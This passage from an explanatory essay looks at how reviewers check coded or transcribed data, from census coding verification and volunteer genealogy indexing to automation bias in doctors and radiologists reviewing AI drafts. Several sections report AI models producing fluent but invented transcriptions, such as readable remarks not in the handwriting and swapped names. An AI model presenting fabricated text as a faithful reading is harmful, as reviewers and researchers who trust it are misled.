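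Lyberg uses an example from earlier work by Harris to show how two hasty coders can outvote a careful one. Under the instructions for coding causes of death, coders enter 111 if a certain diagnosis appears on the certificate. A later instruction requires them to look for another diagnosis whenever 111 comes up, and to change the code to 123 if they find it. The hasty coders stop at 111, so the careful coder who reads on and enters 123 loses the vote and gets an error on their record. The two-way system can be worse, because if the hasty pair code first, the careful coder never sees the certificate and nothing shows that anyone would have disagreed.

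Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders dragged down good ones in this way, and the evidence did not support it. Lyberg accepts the result but thinks it must happen now and then. During a Swedish census, the office kept issuing new instructions as new cases came up, and the less diligent coders could be slow to learn them, so the conscientious coders would be in the minority for a while.

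In British tests in the 1970s, an expert reviewed occupation codes on which coders had agreed and judged between 0.7 and 1.8% of them to be wrong. This was only one expert's judgment, and Lyberg doubts that true experts exist in coding this complex. Still, the figures are close to Harris's 1.5% for unanimous codes. Both are low compared with the error rate that remained after dependent verification of the Swedish industry codes, although the original error rates may have been very different.

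Coders who never see each other's work still use the same manual, and so they can all follow it into the same mistake. When Statistics Sweden looked into the causes of industry coding errors in its labour force survey, it could blame only about 24% of them entirely on the coder. Most came from the category system or from the reference material that coders used to apply it. Adding more coders does nothing about an instruction that misleads everyone. (How much a second reader is worth when the two readers' errors go together is a question with its own mathematics.)

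The office got better results by changing the categories. Many people had described their jobs too vaguely for the detailed 1970 list, so for the 1975 census the designers merged some occupations that coders could not reliably tell apart, such as chemists and physicists. They also let coders use "non-specified" categories more often when an answer was unclear. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% to almost 8%, though the new categories may not explain the whole drop, because the 1975 census also had fewer items to code. After the merger, the census could no longer count chemists separately from physicists.

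### What the cheaper check is good for

Offices went on using dependent verification even though independent verification is more reliable. Lyberg cites a 1976 US Census Bureau memo that lists the dependent method's advantages, which are that it is quick and fairly cheap, takes little clerical work and hardly disrupts production. In the 1965 Swedish census, verification cost a little over 20% as much as the coding itself, while coding everything a second time would have cost about 100%.

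In the industry results, dependent verification removed 27 of 80 errors. A perfect independent check would have removed all 80, about three times as many, for up to five times the money. (The true cost ratio would be smaller, because the Swedish office kept its costs down by verifying some of the forms only on a sample basis.) An office that wanted to remove as many errors as possible on a fixed budget might therefore have preferred dependent verification. It would not have been enough for an office that needed a low error rate, though, because 9.7% of the industry codes were still wrong afterwards.

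The type of item also matters. According to Harris, dependent verification is more effective for items that need no judgement, such as sex, age or place of birth, while an independent system verifies medical coding much more accurately. This fits the Swedish results, where verifiers removed a larger share of errors from the one-digit household item than from industry. Dependent verification may be enough for errors that are obvious once somebody looks.

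Dependent verification also gives faster feedback, because a verifier working through a coder's forms can quickly see that the coder has misunderstood something. With independent verification, the office has to wait for the other codes and match them, and Lyberg reports that it tended to discover late when a coder's work was getting worse. He also believed, though he gives no figures, that any system of checking has a healthy effect on the people whose work it covers, even if it misses many errors.

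Cost kept Statistics Sweden from using independent verification throughout the 1970 census, but by 1986 it had more or less replaced dependent verification with the independent method. In 1982 the United States health statistics office moved its three main medical coding operations from three-way to two-way independent verification and drew smaller samples, which together cut the staff time for measuring quality by 75%. With smaller samples, the office would take longer to notice if coding got worse, but managers accepted this because quality had been high for years.

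### Putting the best coders first

In dependent verification, one person codes and another checks the work. Lyberg argues that the better of the two should do the coding, contrary to the usual view that the better one should check.

Suppose there are two groups of coders of equal size. The good coders get 10% of codes wrong and the weaker coders get 20% wrong, but both groups catch half of the errors in the work they check. If the weaker group codes and the good group checks, 10% of codes are still wrong after checking. If they swap roles, only 5% are still wrong, with the same people doing the same amount of work.

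This assumes that both groups are equally good at checking. Lyberg thought that was roughly true, because the Swedish evaluations had found that the share of errors caught was fairly stable. But swapping could still help if the weaker group were much worse at checking. If the good coders caught 50% of errors as checkers, swapping would help as long as the weaker group caught any at all. If the good coders caught 75%, the usual arrangement would leave a 5% error rate, and the weaker group would need to catch more than half of the errors for swapping to help. The calculation also ignores correct codes that weak checkers might change to wrong ones, but Harris found that verifiers almost never did this, so the loss would probably be small.

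Planners suggested the idea for both the 1965 and the 1970 Swedish censuses, but Lyberg writes that managers seemed to have a psychological resistance to it. In the United States, most of the Census Bureau's quality control plans for economic surveys also went against it, recommending the most experienced staff as inspectors unless the inspectors could come from a separate unit. Cevis and Peregoy report that the processing centre often ignored this recommendation, partly because of wages. Data entry clerks could earn bonuses for fast production but not for inspection, so skilled clerks lost money when they inspected. The centre therefore rotated everyone through the inspection job to give all of them a chance at the bonus.

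Applied to AI output, Lyberg's advice would be to improve the draft before trying to improve the reviewer. The arithmetic carries over only if reviewers keep catching the same share of errors as errors become rarer. Laboratory work on rare targets gives reason to doubt that they do, but Eckman's listers did better on the more accurate lists, which gives some reason to hope so.

### When computers joined the coders

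Statistics Sweden first used a computer for regular coding in its 1978 survey of household spending, in which families kept diaries of what they bought. The program's dictionary began with 1,459 descriptions of goods, each with a code that specialists had chosen. The program assigned the code when a diary entry matched a description, and otherwise left the code blank for a clerk to fill in. Over the whole survey, it coded 65% of the entries, with an error rate below 1%.

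The program coded the easy entries and the clerks coded the hard ones, so the clerks never saw a code suggested by the program. The office could have had the computer code more entries by matching on fragments of words, but it chose not to because that part of the dictionary was less accurate. Lyberg puts the saving over purely manual coding at only 2 to 5%, because preparing each computer run took a lot of human work.

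The US Census Bureau's system for classifying businesses, which Cevis and Peregoy describe, was closer to a modern drafting tool. A clerk could type in a few keywords from a company's form and choose from the possible industry codes the program displayed. In manual coding, an inspector looked over the code a clerk had chosen. With this system, the Bureau had a second clerk process a sample of the businesses again from the start, without seeing the first clerk's choices, and then compared the two results by computer. But both clerks used the same program, so if it left the right code off the list for one of them, it could easily do the same for the other.

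Most offices still can't afford to code everything twice. *A Model-Assisted Approach for Finding Coding Errors in Manual Coding* (2021) notes that researchers usually have a random subset of answers coded twice to see how well coders agree, and leave most answers coded only once. It proposes training a statistical model to predict which single codes are most likely to be wrong, so that any money left for second coders is spent on those answers. Since the model only chooses which answers to send, the second coder can still work without seeing a code suggested by a person or a machine.

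## What happened when archives moved from transcribing to correcting?

Archives also struggle to get everything read twice, although most of their readers are volunteers. Nobody can search a photographed census page until someone has typed out its names and dates, a step genealogists call indexing. Volunteers used to do this typing, but many now check an existing reading, which at first came from another volunteer and more recently from a machine.

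### Two transcribers and an arbitrator

FamilySearch, the genealogy organisation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, long relied on double keying. As Melissa S Himes, a volunteer, described it in a 2021 forum thread, *Where do I find accuracy of indexing projects*, two people indexed the same batch of records. If they agreed on everything, the batch went to publication, and if not, it went to an arbitrator. The arbitrators were volunteers too, and according to FamilySearch's *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories* they needed to have indexed at least 2,000 records. There were too few arbitrators, and in 2013 nearly four million images were waiting for arbitration.

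Hansen, Schone and colleagues (2013), in *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing*, tested a less labor-intensive way to transcribe records in a field experiment with 2,000 images from the 1930 US census. In the existing method, two volunteers transcribed each record independently and an arbitrator settled any differences. In the alternative, one volunteer transcribed the record and another reviewed the transcription, which is draft-first review with a human draft. The researchers scored both methods against a reference transcription.

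Reviewing took about half as long as transcribing. Transcribing a record once and reviewing it therefore takes about 1.5 times the work of a single transcription, while the older method takes two transcriptions plus the arbitrator's time, so review saves at least a quarter of the work. Review was less accurate for some fields but not all. Reviewers missed more errors than the older method did, but they introduced fewer new ones. Which effect matters more depends on how often the first transcriber gets a field wrong.

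The researchers also tried adding an arbitrator after the reviewer. This did not make the results more accurate, and the arbitrators sided too often with the first transcriber even though they saw both answers.

The reviewers were new to the method, so the experiment may understate what practised reviewers would catch. It may also understate the time saved.

When two volunteers at the Missouri State Archives transcribe a record differently, a third transcribes it again instead of looking at both versions and choosing one. The archive accepts the third version if it matches either of the others, and staff step in only when all three differ. Archive staff described this method in a talk published by the transcription platform FromThePage. It is close to the two-way system that census offices used in 1970.

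### When volunteers can see earlier readings

Zooniverse, a large platform for volunteer research, also began with independent readings and then tested collaborative transcription. *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, by Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, describes an experiment that ran from January to September 2018 on letters from the Boston Public Library's anti-slavery collection. The platform split its logged-in volunteers into two groups of about 1,600 and 1,500 and gave both the same letters.

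Volunteers in the individual group marked a line of handwriting and typed what they read, without seeing anyone else's version. In the collaborative group, the first person to open a letter did the same, but later volunteers saw which lines already had a transcription. They could click on a line, pick an earlier reading from a list, and submit it unchanged or edited. They could also ignore the earlier work and start again. In both groups, software merged the versions of each line, and a line counted as finished once an average of three people agreed on its words.

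To compare quality, an expert transcribed five randomly chosen letters, 19 pages in all. The collaborative version was closer to the expert's on 14 pages, the individual version was closer on four, and they tied on one. The difference was statistically significant, although pages from the same letter are not independent tests. The individual version did especially badly on two pages because many volunteers had skipped the cramped lines at the bottom. A third page had no individual data because of a technical fault. When the researchers removed all three pages, the collaborative method still did better.

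Some of the advantage may come from how the software merges transcriptions, so the result may be weaker evidence against independent reading than it seems. In one example, three volunteers typed "cannot think" and a fourth typed "can not think". The software lined up the words, kept the most popular one in each position, and produced "cannot not think", even though all four people had read the words correctly. Volunteers who start from an earlier reading are more likely to use the same spacing, so the software is less likely to make this kind of error. Because the experiment compares two complete systems, it can't show that people read handwriting more accurately after seeing someone else's attempt.

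Volunteers who opened the list of earlier readings submitted one without editing it about 80% of the time. Blickhan and colleagues take this as a sign that the first readings were good, which is reasonable given the results on the test pages. But volunteers who approved whatever they found could produce the same figure, and nobody measured how many of the accepted readings were wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy in this system, because a line can reach the threshold of three when one person types it and two others click on it. In the individual group, three people had to arrive at the same words separately.

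The collaborative group worked much faster. With slightly fewer people, it submitted 31% more lines than the individual group. It finished its letters in October 2018, when the individual group was less than half done. Zooniverse closed the individual version and moved the whole project to the collaborative one.

### Is correcting a machine's reading faster than typing?

A machine draft takes people almost no work to produce, so correcting one could save even more time, depending on how long people take to find and fix the machine's mistakes. Rijhwani, Rosenblum and colleagues (2023) measured this in *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala*, using printed pages in Kwak'wala, an endangered language of the Pacific coast of North America. The books use an old spelling system with many accents and unusual letters, which makes them hard for optical character recognition (OCR), the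 software that turns images of text into characters.

Nine people each transcribed the same nine pages. Each person typed three pages into an empty box, and for the other six the box already held the output of one of two OCR systems. The researchers rotated these three conditions so that every page appeared in all of them and nobody saw a page twice.

After allowing for differences between people and between pages, the researchers estimated that a page took 61.65 minutes to transcribe from scratch and 28.21 minutes to correct from a draft. Better drafts saved more time. Drafts from the basic OCR system took 31.67 minutes per page, while drafts that a second program had already corrected took 24.98.

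The finished transcriptions were about equally accurate with and without a draft. All but one of the 81 had fewer than 1% of characters wrong. In earlier tests on these books, the basic system got 7.9% of characters wrong, and the second program cut that by about half. If the nine pages were typical, people must have removed at least 87% of the errors in the basic drafts and around three-quarters of those in the better ones. The Swedish census verifiers removed only a third to a half of errors.

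One possible reason is that seven of the nine people didn't know Kwak'wala. They could not skim for meaning or accept a word because it seemed to fit, so they had to compare the letters on the screen with those on the page. They also knew that the researchers wanted an accurate copy and were timing each page, and few volunteers would spend 28 minutes on a page.

The accuracy result has a weakness, however. The researchers used the most experienced participant's transcriptions as the reference, but that participant, like everyone else, had started from a machine draft on six of the nine pages. Any machine error that participant overlooked would have counted as correct.

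All nine participants thought correcting was faster, but two still preferred to type. One found it hard to find the places that needed editing. A linguist who preferred correcting liked that it "required less investment of attention", which helps in a tedious job but is also how reviewers miss errors. By contrast, a computer science student argued that not having to type the easy letters left more energy for checking the difficult ones.

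Handwriting projects have tried to make this checking easier. *CENSUS-HWR* (2023) describes a tool that groups snippets of census handwriting by how the software read them. A volunteer might see a screen of images that the software read as "Johnson" and mark any that look different. The marked images then go to a second tool, where people type what they read. Spotting the odd one out is much easier than deciphering each name, but a volunteer could still miss a different name that looks very like "Johnson".

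*More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) describes how people in Norway reviewed about 90,000 machine-read images from a census. The machine's errors were concentrated in the rarer categories. After interviewing the reviewers, who said they put accuracy before speed, the researchers concluded that one reviewer per image was enough and that a careful work culture made separate quality control unnecessary. But careful people can still miss errors, and the pilots who "remembered" cues that were never there are a reason not to rely on interviews alone.

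### The 1950 census

Software was already reading census handwriting well when FamilySearch was testing volunteer review. Nion, Menasri and colleagues (2013) ran a system on eight million snippets of the 1930 US census, which Hansen and colleagues also used. The system could process more than 70% of the complete identity entries automatically, with an error rate similar to human typists'.

Nine years later, on 1 April 2022, the United States opened its 1950 census records to the public. The genealogy company Ancestry used its handwriting software to draft an index of the entire census, and FamilySearch then asked volunteers to review it. According to FamilySearch's *Unlock the 1950 US Census*, volunteers doing the simplest task compared a handwritten name with the indexed one, then confirmed the indexed name, edited it or skipped it for someone else. In a longer task, they grouped people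 into households and checked addresses and other details.

The census contained 151 million names. According to Deseret News, more than 130,000 volunteers had joined the project by the time just over half the names had been reviewed. The original plan was to publish each state once volunteers had checked it. The Legal Genealogist's *The whole thing, AI-created* reports that Ancestry instead released the machine-made index for the whole country after 36 days. People could search for their relatives months earlier, but volunteers had not finished checking the names for most states.

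Later that May, FamilySearch and Ancestry cut the number of fields volunteers reviewed from 70 to 12. An unspecified "alternative method" would cover the other 58, thanks to the accuracy of Ancestry's software, according to the announcement quoted in The Family History Guide's *1950 U.S. Census and FamilySearch* (2022).

The announcement gave no accuracy figure for any field. The two organisations had evaluated the review results so far but did not explain how. If they counted how often volunteers changed each field, the count would have left out any mistakes that volunteers approved, as with the Swedish verifiers. An independent transcription of a few thousand records would have revealed those mistakes. They may have had one, since Ancestry must have tested its software somehow, but outsiders can't judge the decision without seeing it.

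Even if the software was as accurate as they believed, its mistakes followed patterns. FamilySearch warned reviewers that one of the most common was to give everyone in a household the surname of its head. This guess is usually right, and even when it's wrong, the name looks ordinary. A reviewer who sees a household of Millers has little reason to suspect one of them, and a stepson or lodger wrongly listed as a Miller becomes very hard to find under his own surname. The warning at least told reviewers what to look for, and in Skitka's experiment that kind of specific instruction worked somewhat better than general advice.

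Volunteers eventually finished reviewing the names in every state. Meanwhile, the genealogy company MyHeritage made its own index, which the New York Genealogical and Biographical Society's *1950 Census Indexing Progress* recommended for people who are hard to find. Searching both indexes gives researchers some of the benefit of double keying, though nobody has to reconcile the differences.

### Reviewing becomes the volunteers' main job

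In 2025 FamilySearch retired its old transcription tool and moved its volunteers to reviewing. It explained that AI had indexed 1.5 billion images, containing nearly 10 billion names, in 2024 alone (quoted in Bill's Family History Center, 2025). At five seconds a name, checking them all once would take about 14 million hours, or roughly 7,000 people working full time for a year. Volunteers could never have transcribed that many records twice, so for most of them the realistic alternative to an unchecked machine index was probably no index.

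Some volunteers think poor reviewing is making the index worse. In *Quick Name Review*, a thread on FamilySearch's forum, barbaragailsmith1 (2025) wrote that people were approving wrong readings in the quick task, which checks one name at a time. She believed the errors then turned up in the task for checking full names and taught the AI that its mistakes were right. This is one volunteer's anecdote, and another volunteer pointed out that some records go straight to the full-name task, which would explain many of the errors she saw. A third asked how FamilySearch keeps careless reviews from corrupting its models, and nobody in the thread gave a specific answer.

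The fear is plausible if FamilySearch trains its software on these reviews, but the harm from a wrong approval also depends on how many people see each name.

Reviewers may also have no way to correct the software's omissions. In June 2026 MandyShaw1, an ordinary FamilySearch user, wrote in *Thoughts on FamilySearch indexing and Get Involved* that the review tools can only clean up records that the software has already marked out on the page. FamilySearch staff stressed that her guide was unofficial. If she is right, volunteers using these tools never see a baptism that the software overlooked. By contrast, the listers who worked from faulty address lists walked down the street and could have noticed a missing house.

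### Errors that read well

When older OCR fails, it often produces nonsense, which is easy to spot. A language model is more likely to produce a readable sentence. *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription*, from the Center for Digital Research in the Humanities at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, describes how three systems read the handwritten remarks on a 1941 tree-planting form. Gemini 3 appeared to get them right: "Ground preparation good, rows running straight and tamping good." Copilot's version described the soil favorably and called the trees "very satisfactory". Claude's version described trees set in auger holes that a crew dug just ahead of the planters. The Copilot and Claude versions would both look fine to a reviewer who didn't check them against the handwriting.

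The best models are now very good at transcribing handwriting. In American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?*, a documentary editor who tested Gemini 3 Pro after its release in November 2025 called its handwriting recognition "really good". The transcription platform FromThePage added support for the model that month, but noted a historian's warning about the "seductive plausibility" of such output. More accurate models make fewer errors, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

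Medieval court rolls show how these two effects can conflict. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) tested a handwriting model on a deliberately difficult case from outside the period covered by its training data and counted 24 errors in 161 words. After Gemini corrected the text, 10 errors remained, but the researchers thought the corrected version might mislead historians where the rougher one would not.

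Whether the cleaner draft is better depends on how many errors the reader catches. If a historian notices 80% of the mistakes in the rough version, about five remain. The historian would have to catch at least half of the ten mistakes in the Gemini version to do as well. Someone who reads Latin court hand fluently and checks every word should manage that easily, but someone who reads only the transcript might not. Counting errors also gives a misspelt preposition the same weight as a wrong defendant.

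Wrong names are particularly dangerous because a sentence with the wrong name can still be grammatical. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) reports that language models working on similar Latin records sometimes replaced one plausible name with another, or changed a word and so altered the legal substance of the case. Only 2 to 7% of the words in the final text were wrong. Finding these substitutions could require outside evidence, such as another record of the same case.

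Language models can also spoil text that was right. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), a model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". Adding a language model to correct the output lowered the character accuracy of every system in that comparison. This may be partly because the corrector often can't see the original page. The *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026), for example, gave programs only the faulty text and a few facts about the document. Its organisers warned that fluency and a bias toward modern language could be liabilities in this task. Without the page, a program has to guess from context and can easily mistake an old or unusual spelling for an error.

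The Library of Congress' *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?* points out that volunteers who use AI because they can't read the handwriting probably can't check the AI's reading either, and so should not submit it. FromThePage has found that good machine drafts encourage volunteers to take on much harder material than before. That could lead to transcriptions of documents nobody would otherwise have transcribed, but it also gives people drafts they are less able to check.

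### Drafts with gaps, and drafts that disagree

*Lighthouse* (2026), a digital assistant for exploring civil rights archives, kept its old OCR transcripts of 19,504 documents even though many had substantial errors. Pilot tests on handwritten pages had led its developers to prefer losing information to fabricating it. A search will miss a letter if the name is garbled, but an invented name can create a false record of where someone was.

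According to FromThePage's *Make Transcription Easier with AI that Works for You*, the platform keeps the machine's draft but replaces low-confidence words with emoji, so volunteers have to transcribe those words from the image. This can't help with wrong names that the software marks as high-confidence, and the emoji could make volunteers less careful with the rest of the text. In 2026 FromThePage also discussed using AI to pick out human transcriptions that need a closer look, which would avoid showing volunteers a machine's answer.

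Another approach is to show people a word only when two machines read it differently. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used this method on French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two language models read each page separately, and the system accepted any field they agreed on. For the rest, a person saw the image and both readings, with the differing letters highlighted. A second pair of models and another person repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two results.

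On a test page with 380 fields, the models alone got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. After all the checks, the error rate was 0.3%. One person had to look at only 70 fields and the other at 100. They saw two conflicting readings instead of a single answer to approve, although they could still choose the wrong one.

Two errors survived. In one, a faint accent on the name Douvillé looked like a speck of dirt, and every model that transcribed the entry left it out. In the other, three of the four models read "Taibout" as "Taitbout". Both models in the first pair made this mistake, so nobody checked their reading. The models in the second pair disagreed, but their reviewer also chose "Taitbout". The two pairs' results then matched, so the final reviewer never saw the name. Yi attributes the misreading to an end-of-line hyphen that looked like a faded letter. The models may also have supplied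 the name from their training data, since Paris has a rue Taitbout.

Yi then applied the method to a larger sample and kept the 60 columns of text on which the models agreed best. To test whether agreement was reliable, a person checked one agreed field from each column and found no errors. Sixty fields are too few to establish this, because a sample of that size would often contain no errors even if 3% of the agreed fields were wrong. Each pair of models agreed on more than 11,000 fields, so a 3% error rate would mean over 300 undetected errors per pair.

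## How often do people miss errors in AI drafts?

Yi could only estimate how many errors remained in the fields where the models agreed. Researchers who plant known errors, as Eckman did in her address lists, can count exactly how many of those errors remain. Much of the recent work of this kind comes from medicine.

### Doctors with faulty drafts and faulty advice

Some health systems use a language model to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch the mistakes in such drafts. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington edited drafted replies to 18 messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, including harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed the errors in about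 two-thirds of these four drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet in a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so we can't tell how many of these misses the drafts caused. A doctor writing without a draft would probably not have made up the same false statement, but could easily have left out the same warning, in which case the draft would have made no difference.

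In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), both the test group and the comparison group got AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The comparison group, half of the doctors, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

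Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received faulty advice. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The graders didn't know which group each doctor belonged to. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

So faulty advice led to worse diagnoses than good advice, but it may not have been worse than no advice. If doctors would have scored 73% without AI, the unaltered advice raised scores by about 12 points and the faulty advice had no net effect. If they would have scored 85%, the unaltered advice had no net effect and the faulty advice lowered scores by about 12 points. Every doctor in the trial had also taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course didn't fully protect them from the errors, but Sánchez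 (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial can't show whether it helped, because no untrained doctors took part.

A well-known study of radiologists has the same limitation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented them. The first ten were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

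| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy was 80% with correct AI advice, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* correctly describes it, and 20% with bad advice. The 80% is not accuracy without AI, and Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged they had made no comparison with unaided reading.

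The inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly. If they would have rated only 50% correctly on their own, the suggestions helped them overall, even though 12 of the 40 were wrong. A radiologist working alone would presumably rate more than one mammogram in five correctly, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly did some harm, but we can't tell from the table how much.

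### The same readers with and without AI

To measure that harm, researchers need to know how often people get the same cases wrong without the AI. Yan Chen and colleagues tested readers both with and without AI in a study published in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final test set. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers without the tool but only 39% with it.

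The readers seem to have taken the missing mark to mean there was no cancer. Eye-tracking suggests that they kept looking, because on these cases their gaze settled on the image 0.44 times per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain such a large drop in detection, so some readers may have looked directly at the cancer and dismissed it.

More surprisingly, in the 14 cases where the tool had marked something harmless, the median reader correctly cleared 39% with the tool, up from 21% alone, so readers weren't just following its suggestions. They may have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain both results. Since everyone read unaided first, the experiment can't fully separate the tool's effect from the effect of repeating the test.

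False alarms misled less experienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels, once with AI and once without. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings on their own, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19. Although 30 readings per group is a small sample, experience seems to have helped more here than in Dratsch's study, where even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

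Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan used more cases but only six radiologists. The radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI ratings, and then with heatmaps added to show which areas had influenced the AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers had moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, a plausible mistake. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before deciding, they followed 65 of 180 wrong ratings, or 36%. With heatmaps they followed 18%, although by then they had already read the mammograms twice.

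Some of that 36% would probably have occurred anyway. Radiologists can easily differ by one category on the same mammogram, so a few might have chosen the altered rating without seeing it. To measure the harm, one would have to subtract the share who gave that rating when they read unaided.

Studies that compared readers with and without older systems also found harm. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites one in which wrong prompts from an earlier generation of detection software made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided. In another, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy below its baseline, to 61.7%. Neither result indicates how often today's systems go wrong.

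Whether the advice comes from a machine may not matter much. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues comes close to testing whether reviewers accept a figure like the 869 tonnes because an AI supplied it. People wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that wrong advice made accuracy significantly worse regardless of the label.

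In some settings people defer less to machines than to other people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* looked at second readers who saw a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. These results fit anchoring, or a general readiness to take advice, better than a special trust in computers.

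### Do these tests contain too many errors?

Researchers have to plant many errors to get usable results from a few busy doctors. The AI was wrong in 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of Pesapane's ratings, 47% of Chen's cases and half of the cases in Qazi's faulty-advice group. Sánchez notes that Dratsch's error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

The high error rates in these experiments exaggerate the total damage. In Biro's experiment, 22% of the drafts were faulty and two-thirds of those got through, so about 15% of all replies would have reached patients with an error. If only 1% of drafts were faulty and doctors missed every one, 1% of replies would carry a draft error to a patient. Qazi's 14-point gap comes from a group that received bad advice in half its cases, and the average loss would be much smaller if bad advice were rare.

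These tests probably understate the share of errors that reviewers miss in real use, because people tend to overlook rare targets. Reviewers who have just found several mistakes also have good reason to look for more. Eckman's address listers, however, did not fit this pattern.

Cancer was also far more common in the tests than in real screening. Forty of Chen's 60 cases had cancer, while doctors in the large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes found about five or six cancers per 1,000 women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher share of cancers may change how readily readers call a case suspicious. Readers who expect cancer are likely to search harder. In ordinary screening, a mammogram that the AI leaves unmarked is almost always free of cancer, so readers have more reason to pass it quickly. Even so, AI support raised the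 number of cancers found in the Swedish trial, so this risk doesn't mean that it does more harm than good.

Other differences make reviewers look worse in tests than they are in practice. Radiologists in a reader study know that no patient depends on the answer, so they may take less care. Doctors in real clinics can also ignore a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots seldom used the drafted replies and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 message conversations found that the drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). Doctors who expect to rewrite a draft are probably more alert than Biro's participants, most of whom trusted theirs, but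 these doctors can still rewrite a message's tone and miss a wrong dose.

The planted error rates may be fairly realistic for written reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review from September 2026, describes a large study in which raters judged chest X-ray reports. They marked missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and false findings in 11.3%. These rates are not far below the share of faulty drafts in Biro's test, although many of the errors the raters marked may have been less serious.

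The radiologists' own reports were almost as bad, at 17.8% and 9.7%. Researchers who counted only the errors left in edited AI reports could easily blame the draft for mistakes that radiologists make anyway. One pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), avoided this problem. Its three radiologists wrote reports by editing either a simulated AI draft, with one to three errors planted in half the cases, or the standard template they would otherwise have used.

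There is less evidence about clinical notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which some doctors received an assessment from a chatbot. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The trial also had no planted errors, so it can't be used to calculate how often doctors catch them.

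### Correcting a parser's output

A doctor who misses an error may harm one patient. Researchers use labelled data to test models, so an error that a labeller misses can also distort later judgements of the model that made it.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured this distortion using parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. In one example, the parser's draft labels "help" in "you need help" as a verb, and the reviewer changes it to a noun that is the object of "need". The parsers are outdated, but the experiment is still one of the clearest on what happens when people correct a machine's labels.

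The reviewers were five MIT students with two months of training and several more months of practice. They worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, and the researchers randomly assigned their roles for each sentence. One student labelled the sentence from scratch, and another corrected those labels. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. Nobody told the reviewers whether a person or a program had produced the labels. To approve a word's labels, they had to delete a mark beside the word, which was meant to stop them from skipping it without a decision.

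This produced three sets of reference labels for the same sentences, and the researchers scored both parsers against each set. A word counted as right if the parser linked it to the right word and named the relation between them correctly.

| Reviewers made the reference labels by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
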